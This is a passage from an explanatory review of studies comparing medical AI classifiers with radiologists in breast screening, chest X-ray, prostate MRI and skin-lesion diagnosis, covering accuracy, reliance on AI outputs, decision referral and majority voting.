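Evidence on AI alone comes mostly from running programs on old mammograms. In *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography*, Yoon, Strand and Baltzer (2023) pooled 16 retrospective studies with 1.1 million examinations. In six reader studies of ordinary digital mammograms, the AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. In the studies that used radiologists' original decisions from real screening, it was 0.89 for AI and 0.96 for radiologists, although chance could explain that difference.

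Both comparisons may be biased. Radiologists may do worse in a reader study than they do at work. In studies of original decisions, the selective labels problem makes them look better than they are. A cancer that they missed and the AI would have caught counts in the AI's favour only if someone diagnosed it later.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* avoided the difficulty of choosing a threshold by setting the AI's specificity to match that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram, which was 97.6%. At that specificity, the AI had a sensitivity of 68.3% and the radiologist 68.6%. The sample was enriched with cancers, 1,254 in all, including interval cancers. The AI gave its top score to 40% of the interval cancers, which the screening programme's radiologists had passed, but gave lower scores to 7% of the cancers they had found. Because the AI and the radiologists were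 about equally accurate and missed different cancers, combining them should help.

Newer software has not obviously changed this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other programs had reached between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian data. The paper suggests that AI alone may be nearing the limit of its performance. Some interval cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening, or may not yet have existed, and no reader could have found those on the image.

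Results are similar for tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 38,565 patients. The AUC was 0.89 for AI alone and 0.88 for radiologists. AI had a sensitivity of 88%, compared with 76% for radiologists with less than five years' experience, but the figure for those radiologists comes from only 310 patients.

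Lyu and colleagues also compared radiologists with and without AI assistance, and found no significant improvement at any level of experience. Two things weaken this as evidence against assistance. Twelve of the 13 studies were retrospective, and Lyu and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the results as low. They also seem to have compared pooled averages, which can easily miss a modest improvement in each radiologist's performance over their own unaided reading. Still, if assistance had large and reliable benefits in tomosynthesis, 13 studies would probably have shown them.

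### AI as an independent second reader

In MASAI, the AI's output influenced the radiologists while they read. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study of 55,581 women instead kept the two apart and combined their answers afterwards. Two radiologists and an AI program each assessed every mammogram, and, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's results. Mammograms above a set AI score went to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them.

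Because all three readers assessed the same women, the researchers could calculate what different combinations of readers would have found. The counts below come from *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies by Sossavi, Roy and Molière, or follow from its reported rates.

| Readers before the consensus meeting | Cancers found | Women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
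| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1,556 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | about 1,720 |
| AI only | 246 | about 860 |

This is close to the three-way comparison that MASAI lacks. One radiologist with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologist with AI also found 15 more cancers than AI alone, which looks like synergy.

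Adding a radiologist to the AI found more cancers but also led to about 690 more recalls, or around 45 needless ones for each additional cancer. On the earlier assumption that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the AI would have done better without the radiologist, but using both would have been better if a miss were 100 times as bad.

The last row does not quite show AI alone, because people at the consensus meeting reviewed the AI's flags and removed some of its false alarms before recall. The table also counts only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that all three readers missed.

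Simulations on old mammograms have been less favourable to AI as a second reader. In an Australian one that Sossavi and colleagues include, a radiologist with AI found 694 cancers where two radiologists had found 760, and the number of disagreements that needed a further opinion roughly quadrupled. A simulation can understate what the AI would add, because women whom only the AI flagged never had the tests that might have confirmed a cancer. The increase in disagreements is harder to discount, since each one takes up a radiologist's time. Results also depend on how a programme settles disagreements. When a German simulation recalled every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged, the recall rate rose from 13% to 25% and no more cancers were found.

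### AI that decides the clear cases

With decision referral, the AI alone classifies a mammogram as normal if its score is very low or as a recall if its score is very high, and a radiologist decides the cases in between. Leibig and colleagues simulated this in 2022 on 82,851 German mammograms, using cut-offs they had set in advance on separate data. For the cases in between, they used the original decision of the radiologist who had read the mammogram first.

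According to Sossavi and colleagues, the combination of AI and radiologists found 2,508 cancers, and the radiologists alone found 2,439. Recalls fell from 7,723 to 7,071, and radiologists had 63% fewer mammograms to read. The comparison was lenient because Leibig and colleagues compared their method with one reader, and Germany normally uses two. The sample also left out many routine examinations and contained about 29 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, several times the usual rate.

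Decision referral can produce synergy even if the AI and the radiologist are equally accurate overall, as long as each is better on the cases it decides. A radiologist who never sees a mammogram can neither overturn the AI's correct answer nor correct a wrong one, so the method depends on the AI's errors being rare at the extremes of its scores.

CoDoC, a method that researchers at Google and other institutions published in 2023, estimates the range of AI scores in which clinicians were right more often than the AI, and refers new cases in that range to a clinician. It bases the estimate on past cases for which the AI's score, the clinician's own opinion and the true diagnosis are all known. Suppose that the AI was right in 70% of past cases with middling scores and clinicians in 80%, while for very low scores the AI was right in 99.9% of cases and clinicians in 99%. The method would refer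 the middling cases and let the AI clear those with very low scores. The range depends on the AI and the clinicians, so a clinic with weaker readers would refer fewer cases.

The most contentious part of any such scheme is clearing mammograms that nobody has read. The MASAI interim figures suggest that clearing every score from 1 to 7 unread would have saved 30,464 of the AI group's 46,345 readings and missed at most 6 of the 244 cancers that the radiologists found. However, among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed a symptom that the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme without human readers for these mammograms would need another way to act on such reports.

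In Sossavi and colleagues' review, which covers studies published up to January 2024, every test of letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them was a retrospective simulation, and the losses in detection were small. A Danish simulation with 114,421 mammograms found 779 cancers instead of 791 and cut recalls from 2,898 to 2,357. A Swedish one with tomosynthesis found 121 cancers instead of 127. The researchers had generally chosen cut-offs to preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, which partly explains the close match in cancers found. *Performance of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening programmes* (2025), a systematic review of 31 studies up to June 2025, reports that AI alone found about as many cancers as radiologists in ordinary screening populations, but that several major studies had incomplete follow-up of interval cancers. It calls for long-term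 studies before any programme considers AI as a stand-alone reader.

### AI marks shown while the radiologist reads

In the last design, which is closest to CAD, the radiologist still reads every mammogram but sees the AI's marks and scores on the screen. Sossavi and colleagues found two suitable studies, both before-and-after comparisons. In Spain, radiologists found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.8 without, and the recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%. In the United States, they found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.9 without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the recall rate barely changed.

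A much larger German study had similar results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, known as PRAIM, compared 260,739 women whose radiologists used an AI-supported viewer with 201,079 whose radiologists did not. Sossavi and colleagues report that cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI, recalls did not change, and the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds. PRAIM did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of these results.

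The table gives Sossavi and colleagues' pooled results for the three designs. A ratio of 1 means no change from the usual reading, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals. MASAI's interim results are in the second row because the AI's score determined the number of readers.

| Design | Ratio of cancers found | Ratio of recalls | Change in first readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI as independent reader | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23% to 50% fewer |
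| Triage by AI score, including decision referral | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19% to 63% fewer |
| AI marks during reading | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | None |

Triage has the best-supported advantage, since it reduced both work and recalls with no evident drop in cancers detected. The large ratio for marks comes from only two studies and is compatible with no benefit. The first column does not reliably rank the designs, because the studies used different programs, thresholds and comparison groups. The two prospective studies in the review, MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, both did better than the pooled result for their design.

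Who reads the mammogram may matter as much as the design. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes an American study with 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, close to the specialists' 4.76 with AI. The specialists' own rate did not change significantly. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%. This is about 11 extra recalls for each additional cancer detected, far fewer than the 157 that Fenton's team had estimated for CAD.

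Some of that gain came with the help of a breast specialist, who reviewed any mammogram that the AI rated suspicious but the general radiologist passed. Knowing about this review may also have changed how readily the radiologists recalled women. The study had no data on interval cancers. Its lead author works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

Weaker readers gain more, presumably because they have more errors for the AI to correct. In the Dutch CAD experiment, the non-radiologists also improved more than the radiologists. But experienced readers can benefit too. Most of the radiologists in MASAI had more than five years' experience of breast imaging and read thousands of mammograms a year, and with AI they found 29% more cancers while doing little more than half the readings.

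## The chest X-ray experiment: radiologists who underused a better classifier

Agarwal and colleagues designed an experiment to measure how radiologists weigh an AI program's output against their own impression of an image. Screening trials, which count the cancers that radiologists find with AI, don't measure this. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the program's predictions, and the researchers scored the program alone on the same X-rays. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

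### Four ways of reading an X-ray

The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's history and some with both. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the AI from that of the history. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs such as pulse and temperature, and laboratory results. It can settle questions that the image leaves open. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely. The AI used only the image, so only the radiologists ever saw the history.

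The program was CheXpert, which Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It gives a probability for each of several conditions. The main analysis covers two broad ones, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (one in the heart or the space between the lungs).

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 were on the staff of VinMec, a Vietnamese healthcare group. About 60% had already used AI tools for radiology. Before starting, they read a summary of the program's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to answer questions about how it worked. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered the program inaccurate, so open distrust cannot explain much of how they used it.

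The cases came from 324 patients in Stanford's healthcare system. For each condition, radiologists set a slider to the probability that the patient had it, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers used three arrangements:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each of the four ways, and never saw a patient twice.
- The 33 Vietnamese radiologists read 60 patients in all four ways, at least two weeks apart.
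- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Only the last two arrangements had the same radiologist judge the same patient with and without the AI. Seeing an AI prediction in an earlier session had no visible effect on the Vietnamese radiologists' later readings, so the two-week gap seems to have been long enough.

Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital set the "known" diagnosis after seeing both the X-ray and the patient's history. A condition counted as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. If they gave 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%, the average would be 56%, and a radiologist who considered the condition absent would be wrong by this standard, even though two of the five specialists also thought it was probably absent.

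The researchers paid the companies between $7.50 and $13 per patient. They also offered a randomly chosen group of radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus. Their chance of winning rose as their probabilities came closer to the panel's answers, and the formula was designed so that reporting honest estimates gave them the best chance. Radiologists who could win the bonus may have moved their estimates somewhat further towards the AI's, but they were no more accurate than those who could not.

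### No gain on average

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Most of them would have agreed with the panel more closely if they had simply copied its predictions. But copying was not the best possible strategy. A formula that combined radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists must have had some useful information that the AI lacked. (The researchers fitted the formula to the same data on which they tested it, which flatters it slightly.)

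The researchers compared the four ways of reading by measuring the gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer. A radiologist who gives a condition a 30% probability is off by 0.30 if the panel says it is absent and by 0.70 if present. The table adds up the estimated effects of the AI and the history. The times exclude the 35 radiologists who always read without the AI first, because practice made them faster.

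| What the radiologist saw | Average gap from the panel | Seconds per patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X-ray only | 0.226 | 154 |
| X-ray and AI | 0.229 | 160 |
| X-ray and history | 0.217 | 162 |
| X-ray, history and AI | 0.221 | 167 |

The history reduced the average gap by 4%. The AI's predictions increased it by about 1%, with an uncertainty range from a 2% decrease to a 5% increase. Assisted radiologists therefore showed neither augmentation nor synergy on average. The AI also added about 6 seconds, or 4%, to the time spent on each patient, whereas the German radiologists in the PRAIM mammography study had read faster with AI.

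Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities about 18% closer to them, so the radiologists had not ignored the AI. The effect on accuracy depended on what the AI predicted. When it put the probability of a condition below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction agreed with the panel more closely than those who did not. When its probability was in the middle of the range, those who saw it did worse and made more wrong decisions about follow-up. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. There were too few predictions above 80% to judge their effect.

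The AI's lead over the radiologists depends heavily on how the researchers defined the correct answers. When they replaced the Mount Sinai panel's judgments with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI was better than only 43% to 48% of radiologists. But none of the alternative standards showed a large benefit from assistance, with estimates ranging from a 3% improvement to a 9% deterioration.

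The evidence that the history helped is weaker. The panel had seen the history too, so a radiologist who saw it would tend to agree with the panel more often even if both drew the wrong conclusion from it. The benefit disappeared when the researchers used a standard based on participants who had seen only the X-ray. It was also too small to distinguish from chance when they left out cases where the panel did not clearly favor either answer.

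The main findings have survived several revisions of the paper. In June 2023, Agarwal and colleagues reported on 180 radiologists and found that the AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of them. Their November 2025 revision for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American institute that does not peer-review its working papers, already included 227 radiologists and the 78% figure. In the August 2026 version, they use a different statistical method to estimate what the best use of the AI would have been, and they state more plainly that accuracy means agreement with the panel.

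### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

If the radiologists had used the AI's predictions correctly, they could not have become less accurate on average, even in the middle of the range, because they could have ignored predictions that added no information. To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

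The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the condition is present divided by the probability of seeing it if the condition is absent. If 30% of patients with a condition get a certain AI score and 5% of patients without it do, that score multiplies the odds by 6.

That factor is correct only if the AI's score is independent of what the radiologist has already noticed. But the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. If a shadow made the radiologist suspicious, it probably also raised the AI's score, and the radiologist has already taken it into account. The factor should instead be calculated among patients who look equally suspicious to the radiologist. If, say, 40% of those with the condition and 20% of those without it get this score, the factor is only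 2.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' behaviour with two weights, *b* for the AI's evidence and *d* for the radiologist's own:

final odds = (own odds)^*d* × (AI's factor)^*b*

An ideal reasoner has both weights equal to 1 and uses the factor that allows for shared evidence. Automation neglect means that *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means that *b* is larger. A radiologist who treats the AI's evidence as independent uses the wrong factor and in effect counts the shared evidence twice. The paper calls this mistake signal dependence neglect.

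The best-fitting version of the model included both mistakes. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own judgement. A weight of 0.26 shrinks a factor of 6 to about 1.6 and a factor of 2 to about 1.2.

Suppose a radiologist starts with odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's score would multiply those odds by 6 if it were independent of the radiologist's assessment, but by only 2 after allowing for the evidence they share. For simplicity, the table gives the radiologist's own odds their full weight.

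| How the radiologist uses the AI | Final odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 1/4 = 0.25 | 20% |
| Uses it correctly | 1/4 × 2 = 0.50 | 33% |
| Gives it too little weight | 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.30 | 23% |
| Counts shared evidence twice | 1/4 × 6 = 1.50 | 60% |
| Makes both mistakes | 1/4 × 1.6 = 0.40 | 28% |

A radiologist who makes both mistakes gets closer to the right answer than one who makes only one. If the radiologist also gave their own odds a weight of 0.88, the final probability would be 32%, which is almost exactly right. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more without explaining the overlap could raise the estimate to as much as 60%. Efforts to reduce automation neglect could therefore make radiologists less accurate.

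The mistakes don't always offset each other. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and that 30% of those with a certain AI score have it. By itself, the score multiplies the odds of the condition by about 2.4. But a radiologist who already puts the probability at 50% has presumably seen something alarming, and most patients with the condition who look that alarming would get a higher score. For this radiologist, the score may therefore be a reason to lower the estimate. If it should halve the odds, the probability should fall to 33%. A radiologist who makes both mistakes would raise it to about 56%. Giving the AI little weight makes the error smaller, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

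The researchers concluded that giving the AI too little weight could not be the radiologists' only mistake. A radiologist who accounts for the evidence they share with the AI but underweights its prediction still adjusts in the right direction, though not far enough, so any decision that changes will improve. Such a radiologist loses much of the AI's benefit but never does worse for seeing its prediction. The radiologists in the experiment, however, did worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range.

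The researchers also grouped the readings by how double counting would affect the AI's evidence, and compared the same radiologists' accuracy on the same patients with and without the AI.

| Effect of double counting on the AI's evidence | Share of readings | Change in average gap with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not exaggerate it | 25% | −0.095 |
| Exaggerates it | 52% | +0.032 |
| Reverses its direction | 23% | +0.042 |

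A negative number is an improvement. The radiologists improved greatly in the quarter of readings where double counting should do no harm, and got worse in the rest. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost zero, in line with the average result. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI's probability was very low, which does not fit another possible explanation, that fear of lawsuits makes them willing to raise a probability but not to lower one.

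The evidence for double counting seems stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. Versions of the model without double counting fitted the data far worse. But people use a probability slider in different ways, so the researchers also converted each radiologist's stated probabilities into the actual frequency of the condition. The weights were then 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own judgement. Both are well below 1, so the radiologists still underreacted to the evidence, but they gave their own judgement only slightly more weight than the AI. The researchers had also not registered this part of the analysis in advance.

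The AI's predicted probabilities may also have caused some of the harm. In the largest group of readings, they averaged about 31%, while the panel judged the two conditions present in only about 15% of cases. A radiologist who took a prediction of 40% literally would have become too suspicious even without counting any evidence twice.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a radiologist

If seeing the AI's predictions helps radiologists in some cases and hurts their accuracy in others, a hospital could show the predictions selectively. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for a hospital that sees the AI's prediction first and then assigns the case to the AI alone, an unaided radiologist or a radiologist with the AI. The policy minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient. They weighted a false alarm half as heavily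 as a missed diagnosis because the radiologists' recommendations implied roughly that ratio.

The chest X-ray experiment showed that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. When the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, seeing that prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI gave an intermediate probability, radiologists did better without seeing it.

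For airspace opacity, the AI alone should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without the AI. When unaided radiologists read every X-ray, they took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their wrong decisions did as much harm as about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 patients. The most accurate way of dividing the cases would reduce that harm and save $4.90 per patient.

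This resembles decision referral in breast screening. In the 2023 version of the paper, one reason for having radiologists and the AI work separately was that radiologists took longer with the AI. The 2026 version treats the time as the same with or without the AI, so the result now depends on the radiologists' mistakes.

If radiologists corrected those mistakes, the best policy would be to show them the AI's prediction in most cases when a missed diagnosis is expensive. At a cost of $10,000 per miss, the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases, because the radiologists would reach the same decisions. The recommendation to keep radiologists and AI apart therefore holds only if training doesn't correct the mistakes, and the experiment did not test training.

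The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment. In practice they would soon learn that they were getting the cases on which the AI is unsure. They would then know roughly what the AI had predicted without being shown the number, and this might change how suspicious they were from the start.

The researchers also worked out the policy for one condition at a time, which assumes that the doctor wants to know about only one. But the AI may find no airspace opacity on an X-ray and still be unsure about the heart. A radiologist would then have to read the X-ray anyway, and the hospital would save much less time.

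The policy also leaves out a fourth option, in which the radiologist gives an unaided probability and a formula combines it with the AI's. The AUC of 0.88 suggests this could be more accurate than the AI alone, and the Dutch mammography experiment had some success with a similar method. It would save no time on the cases radiologists read, and they might report different probabilities if they knew a formula would adjust them. The researchers left that problem for later work.

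### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists who read the same patients with and without the AI were more accurate with it. A hospital that could identify these radiologists in advance could give the AI only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for a way to identify them using data from 140 of the radiologists, covering 15 conditions.

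The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimate was from the panel's average probability, on a scale of 0 to 100. The AI's average effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. After a correction for chance variation, the half who gained most improved by an average of 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. These numbers are small partly because most of the 15 conditions are rare, and for a rare condition nearly every estimate is close to the right answer.

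Yu and colleagues tried to use three characteristics to predict which radiologists would gain from the AI: years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools. None predicted this reliably, alone or together. When the three were combined, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Each figure could be off by about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest relationship, but not one strong enough to help much in choosing who should get the AI.

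Radiologists who were less accurate without the AI did not reliably gain more from it. They appeared to improve by about 0.3 points more for each additional point of unaided error, but this was an illusion caused by regression to the mean. A radiologist who happens to have a bad day without the AI will probably do better on the next reading with or without it, and so will seem to have benefited from the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's unaided accuracy on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

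Reversion to the mean could affect any study that uses the same readings to identify weak readers and to measure how much they gain. It is less of a worry for the mammography studies in which non-radiologists or general radiologists gained more than specialists, because those studies grouped readers by training rather than by their results on the day. But it may exaggerate the contrasts in the last table above, since the radiologists' unaided estimates both helped to sort the readings and served as the baseline. It does not affect the finding that harm occurred in the middle of the AI's range, because that analysis sorts cases only by the AI's prediction.

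The AI's accuracy did matter. Yu and colleagues found that larger AI errors made assistance less helpful or more harmful, both for all the conditions combined and for about half of them individually. In Medical Xpress' *Does AI help or hurt human radiologists' performance?* (2024), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both papers, concludes that hospitals need to personalise AI assistance. That is reasonable in principle, but his own study found no characteristic of radiologists that a hospital could use to do it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more promising candidate from Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is plausible, since radiologists have to know when to doubt their own judgement to know when to defer.

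### How far the result generalises

Other studies of chest images have found more benefit from AI assistance. *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, a systematic review, found that people reading chest X-rays and CT scans generally did better with AI. Less experienced readers gained more in some of the studies it reviewed, and more experienced readers did in others.

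In *Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities*, twelve physicians read 230 chest X-rays with and without a commercial program, and their average AUC was 0.886 with it and 0.861 without it. The program alone scored 0.867 on the full set of 6,006 patients. If it did about as well on the 230, physicians using the program did better than either the program or the physicians alone. The patients had also had CT scans, which show much more than an X-ray and so establish the true diagnosis more firmly than a panel's opinion of the same image. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had far more participants, but it shows only that assistance from a good classifier can fail, not that it usually does.

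The classifier was also old. CheXpert dates from 2019, shrinks each X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels and gave the radiologists only a list of probabilities. A more accurate program would probably make fewer predictions in the middle of the probability range, where the harm occurred, but it would also leave the radiologist fewer errors to correct.

There is little sign that reading old cases on a remote website, with no patient waiting for the result, made the radiologists less careful. Most of them read scans remotely for a living, and they disagreed with the panel in roughly 19% of cases, about as often as the Stanford radiologists who had originally diagnosed the patients did.

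A more serious limitation is that the radiologists had little time to learn how to use the AI. At 2.8 minutes per patient, radiologists who read 60 patients spent less than three hours on the task, and they had seen only 50 example predictions beforehand. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial used their program for many months and got feedback on the women they recalled for further tests. To learn how much an AI's prediction adds to their own judgement, radiologists would need similar feedback on cases where they and the AI disagreed.

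## Prostate MRI: single radiologists below the AI, their majority vote above it

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, gave eight radiologists feedback of this kind. The radiologists read prostate magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans with an AI program's help, learned how accurate they and the program had been, and then read more scans. On average, they were less accurate than the AI alone both before and after the feedback. Before the feedback, however, a majority vote of the eight was slightly more accurate than the AI.

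### Two phases and their results

Doctors use prostate MRI to help decide which men need a biopsy, and even experienced radiologists often disagree about the scans. The radiologists judged whether each man had clinically significant cancer, roughly cancer dangerous enough to need treatment. Biopsy or surgery had confirmed the answer for every test case, which made the standard more reliable than the panel's opinion in the chest X-ray experiment. But doctors mostly biopsy men they suspect have cancer, so the healthy men's scans were probably harder to recognize as healthy than usual.

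The radiologists worked in the United States, Turkey and Italy, and five of them described their experience with prostate MRI as advanced or expert. The researchers had trained the program on 1,211 other cases. It gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspicious area, but did not show a probability.

In the first phase, each radiologist read 75 cases, 23 of them with significant cancer. For each case, they recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. The second phase began at least 30 days later and had 100 cases, 50 of them from the first phase. Of the 100, 32 had significant cancer. The radiologists first saw a page showing the AI's accuracy and their own accuracy with and without it. They also saw the AI's answer for each case immediately, without first recording a diagnosis.

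The table gives accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity in brackets, all in per cent.

| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average unaided radiologist | 63.2 (78.3 / 56.5) | Not measured |
| Majority vote, unaided | 68.0 (82.6 / 61.5) | Not measured |
| Average assisted radiologist | 66.2 (80.4 / 59.9) | 69.6 (83.2 / 63.2) |
| AI alone | 69.3 (82.6 / 63.5) | 76.0 (87.5 / 70.6) |
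| Majority vote, assisted | 73.3 (87.0 / 67.3) | 75.0 (87.5 / 69.1) |

A program that cleared every man would also have scored 69.3% in the first phase. But the AI had higher sensitivity and specificity than the average assisted radiologist in both phases, so the choice of measure doesn't explain its lead.

### Why the radiologists fell short of the AI

The eight radiologists made 600 readings in the first phase. The AI's answer was right in 416 of them. In their final answers, the radiologists corrected 64 of the AI's errors but changed 83 of its right answers to wrong ones, which left 397 correct, or 66.2%.

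Seeing the AI's answer still helped the radiologists, who corrected 29 of their own mistakes and abandoned only 11 right answers. *AI-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Using Biparametric MRI and PI-RADS v2.1* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a study of 646 men and four doctors, who rarely gave up a correct judgement to match a wrong AI output.

The radiologists in Chen and colleagues' experiment seldom changed their minds. Their first answer differed from the AI's in 181 readings, and they switched in only 37, although the AI was right in 109 of the 181. Chen and colleagues blame under-reliance on the AI, much as the chest X-ray researchers found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Under-reliance explains why the radiologists scored below the AI, but relying on it completely would only have given them the same score. The AI's answer was just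 a yes or no, which gave them little help in spotting its errors, and in a survey afterwards some asked for a probability of cancer. None of the eight radiologists got more cases right than the AI's 52, and the one who matched it had overruled it only twice.

In the second phase, the radiologists' final answers agreed with the AI's in 78.4% of readings, up from 75.5%. Their accuracy scores also rose, from 66.2% to 69.6%, but the AI's rose by more, which suggests the new cases were easier. On the 50 cases that appeared in both phases, the assisted radiologists scored 65.7% the first time and 64.7% the second, while the AI scored 70.0%.

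More agreement with the AI did so little for accuracy for two reasons. The first is that agreement rose by only three percentage points, and 64 of the 147 final answers that contradicted the AI in the first phase were right. Switching enough of these 147 answers to the AI's at random to reach 78.4% agreement would have raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The other is that the radiologists became no better at telling when to disagree. Between the first phase and the second, the share of the AI's right answers they overruled fell from 20% to 18%, but the share of its errors they corrected also fell, from 35% to 32%. The feedback gave only totals, such as how often they had changed their minds and been right, so they couldn't learn from it which scans the AI gets wrong. The feedback didn't increase their trust in the AI either, which averaged 3 out of 5 after the first phase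 and 2.5 after the second.

The experiment did not test the feedback separately from showing the AI's answer first, so it cannot distinguish their effects. It also tested only eight people and one program.

Larger studies of prostate MRI have produced different results on how much AI helps. In Consultant360's *Multinational Study*, 61 radiologists from 53 centres in 17 countries improved with AI from 94.3% to 96.8% in sensitivity and from 46.7% to 50.1% in specificity, and the less expert readers gained more. The AI alone was again more accurate than the radiologists, whether or not they used it. But *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (Cuocolo, 2026) tested a commercial program with six readers, from residents to experts, and found no significant improvement in accuracy.

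### Why voting helps

A majority vote can be more accurate than any of the voters if they make different mistakes. Take three readers who are each right 70% of the time, and suppose their errors are independent, so that one reader's mistake on a case makes the others no more likely to be wrong. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

3 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.441

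The total is 0.784, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the three readers always give the same answer, the vote repeats it and is right 70% of the time. If they give identical answers on half of the cases and independent ones on the other half, the vote is right 74.2% of the time.

Majority voting can also reduce accuracy. If a tumour looks harmless to most radiologists, a majority vote will usually miss it too. On a type of case where each reader is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent readers is right 35.2% of the time.

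Radiologists' errors overlap a good deal because some scans are hard for everyone. The eight assisted radiologists had an average accuracy of 66.2%. If their errors had been independent and every case had been equally hard, their majority vote would have been right about 82% of the time. The actual vote, with ties settled by the radiologists' stated confidence, was right 73.3% of the time.

The evidence that this majority vote was better than the AI alone is weak. The vote got 55 of the 75 cases right and the AI got 52. Chen and colleagues call the difference statistically significant, but their calculation drew samples of 400 from only 75 cases, which understates the role of chance. Even if the vote had corrected three of the AI's errors and introduced none, a result that lopsided would occur one time in eight if the two were equally accurate. In the second phase, the vote got 75 of 100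 cases right and the AI got 76.

It is much clearer that the majority vote was more accurate than the average radiologist. Voting raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points for unaided radiologists, and for assisted ones by 7.1 points in the first phase and 5.4 in the second. The gain may have been smaller in the second phase because everyone saw the AI's answer at the start, which could make their errors more alike, but the difference is too small to be confident of that.

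### Individuals and groups in the skin-lesion study

An older study gives better evidence for combining a group with an AI. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, to assign images of pigmented skin lesions to one of seven categories. Each person diagnosed an image, saw some form of computer support and then diagnosed it again.

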